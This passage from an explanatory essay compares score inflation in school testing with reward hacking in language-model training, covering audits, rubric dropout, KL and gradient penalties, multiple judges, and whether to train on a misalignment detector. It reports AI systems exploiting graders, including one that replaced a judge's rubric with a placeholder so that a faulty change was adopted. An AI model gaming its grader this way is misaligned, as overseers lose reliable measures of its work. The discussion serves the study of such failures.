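$$\operatorname{var}(y)-2k\operatorname{cov}(x,y)+k^2\operatorname{var}(x)$$

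It is smallest where its slope with respect to *k* is zero, which gives

$$k=\frac{\operatorname{cov}(x,y)}{\operatorname{var}(x)}$$

The variance of *x* includes any error in the reported gains, so a noisier test gets a smaller *k*.

For 2015–2024, leaving out the pandemic period from 2019 to 2022, the average change was 0.041 on state tests and −0.008 on NAEP. The covariance was 0.00168 and the variance of the reported gains about 0.0075, so *k* is about 0.22. For a state that reports a gain of 0.10, the prediction is

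$$-0.008+0.22\,(0.10-0.041)\approx 0.005$$

Subtracting the average excess of 0.049 would have given 0.051, ten times what the formula gives. The formula gives less because most of the difference between states' reported gains doesn't show up on NAEP. It predicts no improvement unless a state reports a gain of nearly 0.08.

The table gives, in standard deviations, the typical error of each way to estimate a state's true NAEP change. The figure for the national average follows from the variance that reardon and colleagues report.

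| Estimate | Typical error |
|---|---|
| The state's reported gain | 0.087 |
| The reported gain minus the average excess | 0.072 |
| The state's own NAEP result | 0.046 |
| The average NAEP change, for every state | 0.032 |
| Prediction from the reported gain | 0.025 |
| Prediction from the reported gain and NAEP together | 0.022 |

The prediction is more accurate than NAEP's own result, but so is assigning the national average to every state, because true changes differ so little between states. State scores reduce the error from 0.032 to 0.025, which still leaves the estimate of 0.005 compatible with anything from a loss of about 0.045 to a gain of about 0.055.

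reardon and colleagues also predicted periods that they had left out when they fitted the model. The typical difference from the measured NAEP changes ranged from 0.039 to 0.064. That is roughly what one would expect, since NAEP's noise and the prediction's own error together come to about 0.052. Their estimate of the state tests' precision may be too high, because it leaves out errors in linking one year's test to the next. This doesn't alter the predictions, which depend only on the total variance of the reported gains.

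The method is better for describing many states than for judging one. It pulls every prediction towards the average, so it underestimates the states that improved most and overestimates those that did worst. It also doesn't explain the excess, which could come from inflation or from real progress on content that NAEP doesn't emphasise. The excess also varied, from close to zero in 2011–2013 to 0.085 in 2013–2015, when few states had comparable tests.

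### A training run with few audits

The same arithmetic can apply to a language model, with intervals of training in place of states. Suppose an engineer has the grader's score every 50 steps and pays experts to audit 30 of these 50-step intervals, drawn from several runs. The average gain per interval is 2 points on the grader and 0.5 on the audit. The variance of the score gains is 4 and their covariance with the audit gains is 1, so *k* is 0.25. If the score rises by 4 points in an interval, the predicted audit gain is 0.5 + 0.25 × (4 − 2), or 1 point.

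If the experts then audit that interval too, the engineer can combine the two results. Let *p* be the prediction, *v* its error variance, *a* the audited gain and σ² the variance of the audit's noise. The best combination is

$$p+\frac{v}{v+\sigma^2}\,(a-p)$$

Suppose the audited gains have a variance of 1.25, of which 0.75 is noise. True gains then have a variance of 0.5. The score accounts for cov²/var(*x*), or 0.25, which leaves *v* at 0.25, so the audit gets a weight of 0.25. If this small audit finds a loss of 1 point, the combined estimate is still a gain of 0.5. If the experts had marked four times as many answers, the audit's weight would be 0.57, enough to turn the estimate into a loss of about 0.1.

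This assumes that the audit measures the target without bias and that its errors are independent of the score's. The two should therefore use different prompts, and their judges shouldn't tend to make the same mistakes. The engineer should choose the audited intervals at random or on a fixed schedule, not because something looked wrong. Neighbouring intervals share a saved model. If the audit overrates that model, the earlier interval's gain looks too large and the later one's too small, so 30 consecutive intervals provide less information than 30 separate ones.

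The assumption most likely to fail is that the relationship between scores and quality stays constant. States in one period are reasonably alike, but a model can start to exploit its grader halfway through a run. If the score then jumps by 10 points in one interval, the formula predicts an audit gain of 2.5 points, even though quality may have collapsed. The estimate is useful for filling in values between audits, not for forecasting, and an unusually large score gain is a reason to run an audit at once.

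### How an audit wears out

An audit stays independent only while nobody acts on its results. Suppose an engineer saves 20 copies of a model during training, audits all of them and releases the one with the highest result. If the copies are really equally good, the winner is just the one with the luckiest audit. With independent noise that follows a bell curve, the best result exceeds the true quality by this much on average:

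| Copies compared | Excess, in standard deviations of the noise | Excess if the noise has a standard deviation of 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.16 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.1 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 3.7 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 5.0 |

The excess is smaller if the engineer audits every copy on the same prompts, because the copies then share some of the luck. Auditing the winner again on fresh prompts removes the part of the excess that comes from luck in the answers or prompts.

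Fresh prompts don't correct the audit's own faults. Suppose the audit judge gives long essays slightly higher scores, and every month the company tries several training designs and keeps the one with the best audit result. Designs that produce longer essays will win a little more often. After a year, the essays may be much longer and the audit results higher, although no update used the audit as a reward. Selection between designs has fitted the learners to the audit's bias, much as selection between copies led Krueger and colleagues' programs to exploit their influence.

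People can also make an audit less useful in a more direct way. An engineer who reads the failed answers may write new training prompts to fix them, which may well improve the model but means the audit's questions are no longer new to it. In schools, teachers and test-preparation companies look for patterns in the hidden audit questions as they do in the rest of the test. Koretz and Béguin think the risk is limited if the audit questions have little in common, since coaching for a rare kind of question earns few marks. They also suggest giving audit questions to only a sample of pupils in the first year, so that most pupils who see them in the second year have not seen them before.

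An engineer can measure how much an audit has worn out by comparing it with a reserve audit that has played no part in any decision. The formula for the missing share still applies, with the used audit in place of the grader. If the score on the used audit has risen by 0.40 since the company began to rely on it, and the score on the reserve has risen by 0.25, then 37.5% of the used audit's gain is missing from the reserve. The comparison is meaningful only if both audits cover the same target. If the company abandons a design because of the reserve result, it has started to wear out the reserve as well.

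## Ways to slow the drift

An audit can show that scores have drifted away from quality, but stopping the drift requires a change to the loop. One such change is to retrain the grader on fresh judgements. The others alter how the grader samples the work, how strongly the scores influence the learner, how many graders there are, what reward the learner receives for a given score, and who does the checking.

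### Less predictable grading

Pupils can prepare for a test by practising last year's questions only if this year's resemble them. The economist Eric Hanushek suggested in 2009, in a passage Koretz quotes, that schools build a very large bank of questions and give each pupil a random selection. Schools could publish the bank, because a pupil who practises questions on everything in a subject is more or less learning the subject. Random selection makes an element's average test weight equal to its share of the bank. If those shares match the inference weights, reallocation no longer inflates scores on average.

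Building such a bank is the hard part. Koretz argues that test makers would first have to agree on the target in more detail than usual. They would then have to vary the questions' content to limit reallocation and their form to limit coaching. For example, a question about the slope of a line can use words, a graph or an equation. If every graph shows a rising line, pupils may learn a shortcut that fails on falling ones. More varied questions would probably make the rankings of pupils and schools less stable. Koretz thinks this may be unavoidable, since today's tests get some of their precision by repeatedly measuring the same narrow sample. In 2015 Koretz knew of almost no research on how well any such design worked.

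Yang and colleagues tried something similar with AI judges. Their method, rubric dropout, ignores a random part of each rubric at every training step, usually about 30% or 50% of the criteria. If *m* is 1 for a criterion that counts at this step and 0 for one that doesn't, the reward is

$$\text{reward} = \frac{\sum_k m_k w_k c_k}{\sum_k m_k w_k}$$

The judge still marks every criterion in one call, so the method adds no judging costs.

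All the answers to one prompt have to share the same selection of criteria, because the update depends on how their scores compare. The essay rubric gives weights of 1.0 to a clear thesis, 0.7 to evidence, 0.3 to a reply to an objection and 0.9 to having no factual errors. An essay that meets only the thesis and accuracy criteria scores 0.86 if the evidence criterion is dropped and 0.47 if the thesis criterion is dropped. With separate selections, two identical essays could get those two scores, and training would encourage one and discourage the other.

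The table gives the stronger judge's average score, in percent, over steps 400 to 600.

| Learner | Medical: full rubric | 30% dropped | 50% dropped | Science: full rubric | 30% dropped | 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4 billion | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7 billion | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

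The largest gains were 7 points on science and 3 on medicine. The medical gain is doubtful because when Yang and colleagues repeated that run, the learner averaged 23.1%, slightly below the run with the full rubric. The science gains are more convincing because all six are positive and several are large. But even on science, dropout only slowed the decline. The largest learner lost 21.5 points from its peak with the full rubric, 18.0 with 30% of it dropped and 16.4 with 50% dropped. On medical questions, dropping 60% did slightly worse than dropping nothing, perhaps because too little of the rubric was left to cover what makes a good answer.

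Yang and colleagues offer a tentative explanation. Dropping half the criteria halves an answer's average lead over its group, and the algorithm's rescaling cancels that out. But a lead that rests on one criterion becomes less reliable than one spread across many. If an answer leads by 1 point on a single criterion, it keeps the whole lead half the time and loses it the other half, so the lead has a standard deviation of 0.5. If it leads by 0.1 on each of ten criteria, the standard deviation is only 0.16. Training therefore reinforces broad improvement more steadily than a trick that satisfies one criterion.

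Unlike Hanushek's bank, dropout doesn't widen what the grader covers. The criteria keep the same relative weights on average, and anything missing from the rubric still has a weight of zero. An answer that wrongly earns full marks on every criterion still gets a full score, whichever criteria are dropped.

Rubrics also contain redundant criteria. In one medical rubric, three criteria all reward saying that a childhood elbow injury becomes rare after about age five. If each of *r* such criteria drops out independently with probability *f*, the requirement disappears with probability *f*ʳ, which is 12.5% for three criteria when *f* is 0.5. Block dropout groups similarly worded criteria and drops each group as a whole, which raises that probability to 50%.

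Block dropout beat ordinary dropout in all six combinations of subject and learner size, by 0.8 to 2.8 points. The largest difference, for the 4-billion-parameter learner on medical questions, comes from only the second of two runs of each method. Over both runs, it is less than 1 point. Block dropout adds little work, since software sorts the criteria into groups once, before training.

### Weaker pressure

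Stopping early would have helped Yang and colleagues' largest learner more than dropout did. With the full rubric, that learner's science score peaked at 67.5%, while the best dropout run averaged 57.4% late in training. An engineer can use both methods, though dropout hardly changed the peak scores.

Stopping at the right time requires finding where quality peaks, which the training judge's score doesn't show. The timing needn't be exact, though. In the earlier invented example of overoptimisation, with *a* at 0.6 and *b* at 0.2, quality peaks at a distance of 7.4 from the starting model. Stopping at 5 or 10 loses only about 6% of the gain, so a few audits may be enough. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) used an automatic detector of reward hacking to decide when to stop. With an ordinary reward model, this gave better results than a KL penalty, as judged by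 GPT-4.

A KL penalty also weakens the pressure, but for Gao and colleagues it did no better than early stopping. At a given distance, it let the learner score higher on the small reward model with no measurable gain in the gold score, which widened the gap between the two scores. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that the penalty's benefit is limited because the learner still optimizes the same flawed reward, even though the penalty limits how much damage that reward can do. The paper adds that some recent large training runs dropped the penalty and still worked well.

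Whether it is safe to drop the penalty seems to depend on the grader. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) trained small models on school mathematics, graded by either an AI judge or a program that checked the answer and its format. The table gives the percentage of test problems the models solved.

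| Training method | AI judge, 0.5 billion parameters | AI judge, 1.5 billion | Program, 0.5 billion | Program, 1.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0 | 37.5 | 3.0 | 37.5 |
| No penalty | 20.7 | 1.9 | 52.1 | 72.9 |
| KL penalty | 24.2 | 55.5 | 44.2 | 72.4 |
| Gradient penalty | 41.0 | 67.8 | 56.2 | 75.7 |

With the AI judge and no KL penalty, the larger model ended up far worse than it started, even though the judge had the right answers. Adding the penalty prevented this. With the program, the penalty limited the smaller model's improvement and made little difference to the larger one. These results are consistent with Gao and colleagues' findings, because a penalty can keep a model from moving too far from its starting point without increasing the improvement at any given distance.

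The gradient penalty in the last row targets rewards that change steeply when the model's parameters change slightly. The idea is that a trick often works only in a specific form, such as a certain pattern of brackets, while real quality should survive small changes. The penalty added little running time, because generating answers takes far longer than the update. But Ackermann and colleagues warn that it could fail, or even do harm, if a grader consistently overrates a broad class of answers. A grader that scores every long essay slightly too high may be such a case. None of their learners had more than 3 billion parameters.

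### More graders and fixed checks

Adding graders helps if they make different mistakes. If five judges each get 20% of answers wrong independently, their majority vote is wrong about 6% of the time. If they all get the same answers wrong, the vote is still wrong 20% of the time. In Rentschler and Roberts's experiments, the four-judge average gave smoother rewards but did not stop the collapse, so it seems to have removed random errors and left the shared ones.

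In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) show how much damage a shared error can do. They trained two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". An answer scored 1 if the judge accepted it and 0 if not, and "I don't know" scored 0.5. To teach caution, they made the judges strict enough to accept only 35% of the untrained model's answers. One judge then rejected eleven of the twelve correct training answers about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia.

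After training, one learner refused to name 98% of the former-state capitals it could name before, on questions held out from training. When Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know", it still got 94% of the refused capitals right. The problem didn't show up in the learner's overall accuracy or refusal rate.

A majority vote of five judges didn't help. It rejected ten or eleven of the same twelve answers, and the two learners then refused 85% and 95% of the capitals. When one of four judges from different companies rejected a right answer, at least two of the other three usually did too. A much stronger single judge caused no such refusals, but Yue and Vance didn't make it as strict. They also tried a grader with no outside knowledge, which rewarded the answer that most of the learner's own samples had agreed on before training. With this grader, the learner lost only about a tenth of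 the capitals and earned nearly the same true reward as one trained on the answer key. The method suits short factual answers but not essays, which have no most common version.

A second assessment can also determine how much weight the first gets. Suppose four essays get 5, 5, 6 and 10, and the last should have got 4. The false score raises the average from 5 to 6.5, so the essay with 6 falls below average and training discourages it instead of encouraging it. *STAR-GRPO* (2026) compares two assessments of each answer and reduces the influence of scores that the second doesn't support. On medical questions, this improved quality according to an independent judge and reduced the credit given for criteria the answers didn't meet. The learner never maximises the second assessment directly, but that assessment still affects training, so it can't also be the audit.

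Some checks don't need an AI judge. A program can confirm that a quotation appears in the cited source or that an essay keeps to its word limit, and confident prose won't change the result. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a system that uses such checks when AI models repeatedly rewrite the instructions for other AI models. A change takes effect only if it passes both the fixed checks and an AI judge, and the model that proposes a change can't apply it. Wahi also plants test cases that no honest system can pass, so a perfect score is a sign of cheating.

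Fixed checks can have faults too. In an early version of Wahi's system, the AI that was meant to improve a judge's instructions replaced the whole rubric with a placeholder. The judge stopped giving usable ratings, and the software filled in a 3 out of 5 each time. Since 3 was close to the human average, the measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the system adopted the placeholder. Wahi's paper is a report from practice, based on single runs on test sets of 9 to 100 cases, so it gives good examples of failures but only weak evidence of how well the remedy works. And programs can check only a small part of what makes an essay good.

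### Pay for rank

Barlevy and Neal (2011), in *Pay for Percentile*, propose a bonus scheme for teachers that works without the repeated questions that exam boards use to compare one year with the next. Officials match each pupil with others who started the year at the same level in similar classes. At the end of the year all of them take the same test, and each pupil gets a percentile rank within the matched group. The teacher's bonus is proportional to the sum of those ranks:

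$$\text{bonus} = B\sum_i p_i$$

Here *p* is the share of matched peers whom pupil *i* equals or beats. If *B* is $500, a pupil who equals or beats 60% of those peers earns the teacher $300. Ranks can be compared across different tests, so officials can write a completely new test each year and give teachers nothing specific to coach for. There is no pass mark, so a teacher gains as much from raising a weak pupil ten percentile points as from raising an average one by the same amount.

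Barlevy and Neal also work out how large *B* should be. If an extra hour of good teaching is worth $5 per pupil and raises the chance of beating a matched peer by one percentage point, *B* should be $500, because 1% of $500 is $5. They prove that teachers then choose the ideal amount of effort, provided luck plays a large enough part in the results. Teachers could agree to put in less effort, but that is harder when each one competes anonymously against many others. Barlevy and Neal acknowledge that the scheme doesn't prevent cheating or reward qualities that no test can rank, such as curiosity.

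Ranks can't show whether pupils as a whole are improving. If everyone improves equally, the bonuses stay the same. Barlevy and Neal would therefore use a second test, with nothing at stake, to track progress. Koretz objects that this would roughly double testing time and that teachers may feel pressure over the second test anyway. Pupils might also make little effort on a test that matters only to their teachers.

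*Pay by Design* reports a randomised trial in western China that compared three ways of ranking teachers by their pupils' scores. Pay for percentile performed best, which is encouraging evidence about motivation. But the trial didn't compare predictable tests with unpredictable ones, so it doesn't show that the scheme reduces score inflation.

Some training algorithms already use relative rewards, comparing each answer with the same model's other answers to the same prompt. This makes the answers even better matched than the pupils compared under pay for percentile. But pay for percentile resists coaching because the test changes, whereas a reward model usually stays the same. If the reward model favors essays that open with a quotation at every step, comparing essays within a group doesn't remove that bias. Rubric dropout is closer to Barlevy and Neal's idea because it grades each group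 on a new selection of criteria, and scores only have to be comparable within the group.

Using only the ranks of the scores has a smaller benefit. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes GOPO, a method that discards the sizes of the scores and keeps only their order, so an extremely high score counts for no more than a narrow win. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) tested a related method on image generation, replacing each image's score from one reward model with the share of other images in its group that it outscored. This substantially reduced a drift towards dark images without changing the reward model. Ranks may do harm when all the answers are about equally good, because they turn tiny and possibly random differences into clear wins and losses.

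Competition within a group can also undermine a reward for variety. Suppose an engineer gives each answer a bonus for differing from the others in its group of *K*. If two answers differ, both earn the bonus, and subtracting the group average cancels it. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, prove that the bonus keeps only this fraction of its intended weight:

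$$\frac{K-2}{2(K-1)}$$

That is zero for two answers, a third for four and three-sevenths for eight, and never reaches a half. They trained a model with 9 billion parameters to match the spread of human opinion on survey questions, using two answers per question. Its error rose from 0.20 to 0.49 as it settled on the majority view. When they instead credited each answer with what it added to the group's reward, the error fell to 0.08. Making answers compete is therefore useful for ranking them by quality, but a reward for variety has to credit each answer for its contribution to the group.

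### Keeping the auditor out of training

A company with one very good grader has to decide whether to train on it or save it for checking. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, a post on the Alignment Forum, argues for saving it, using an invented example. In the example, only 10% of a company's training designs produce an aligned model, meaning one with the aims its designers intended. A test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones.

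Out of 100 models, 10 are aligned. Nine of those pass the test, and so do 9 of the 90 misaligned ones. If the company tries designs at random until a model passes, that model has a 50% chance of being aligned. If the company trains on the test instead, and a model can easily learn to pass without becoming aligned, every model passes and the chance stays at about 10%.

*When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply, objects that a good test also contains information about how to build a better model, and saving it for the end wastes that information. It writes the comparison in terms of odds:

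$$\text{odds after passing} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{aligned})}{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{misaligned})}$$

In the example, saving the test gives odds of 1/9 × 9, which is even. Suppose training on the test makes it useless as a check, so the last fraction falls from 9 to 1. Training on it is still the better choice if that raises the share of aligned models to 60%, but not if the share rises only to 30%. Saving the test is also more expensive, because only 18% of models pass and the company has to train between five and six on average to get one that does. If all the designs share a flaw, as they may when the same people thought of them, trying more won't help much.

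Whether a grader is good to train on depends on whether the learner can more easily do what it rewards or fake it. A grader that checks each claim against its source is a good choice, because the simplest way to satisfy it is probably to represent sources accurately. A grader that responds mostly to a confident tone is a bad choice, and it wouldn't be much use as an auditor either.

A company could also use an excellent grader on a small share of training prompts and have human experts, or a grader built in a different way, do the audit. Rentschler and Roberts largely prevented a collapse by giving the judge the true answer on 1% of problems, which suggests that a little good information in training can help a lot.
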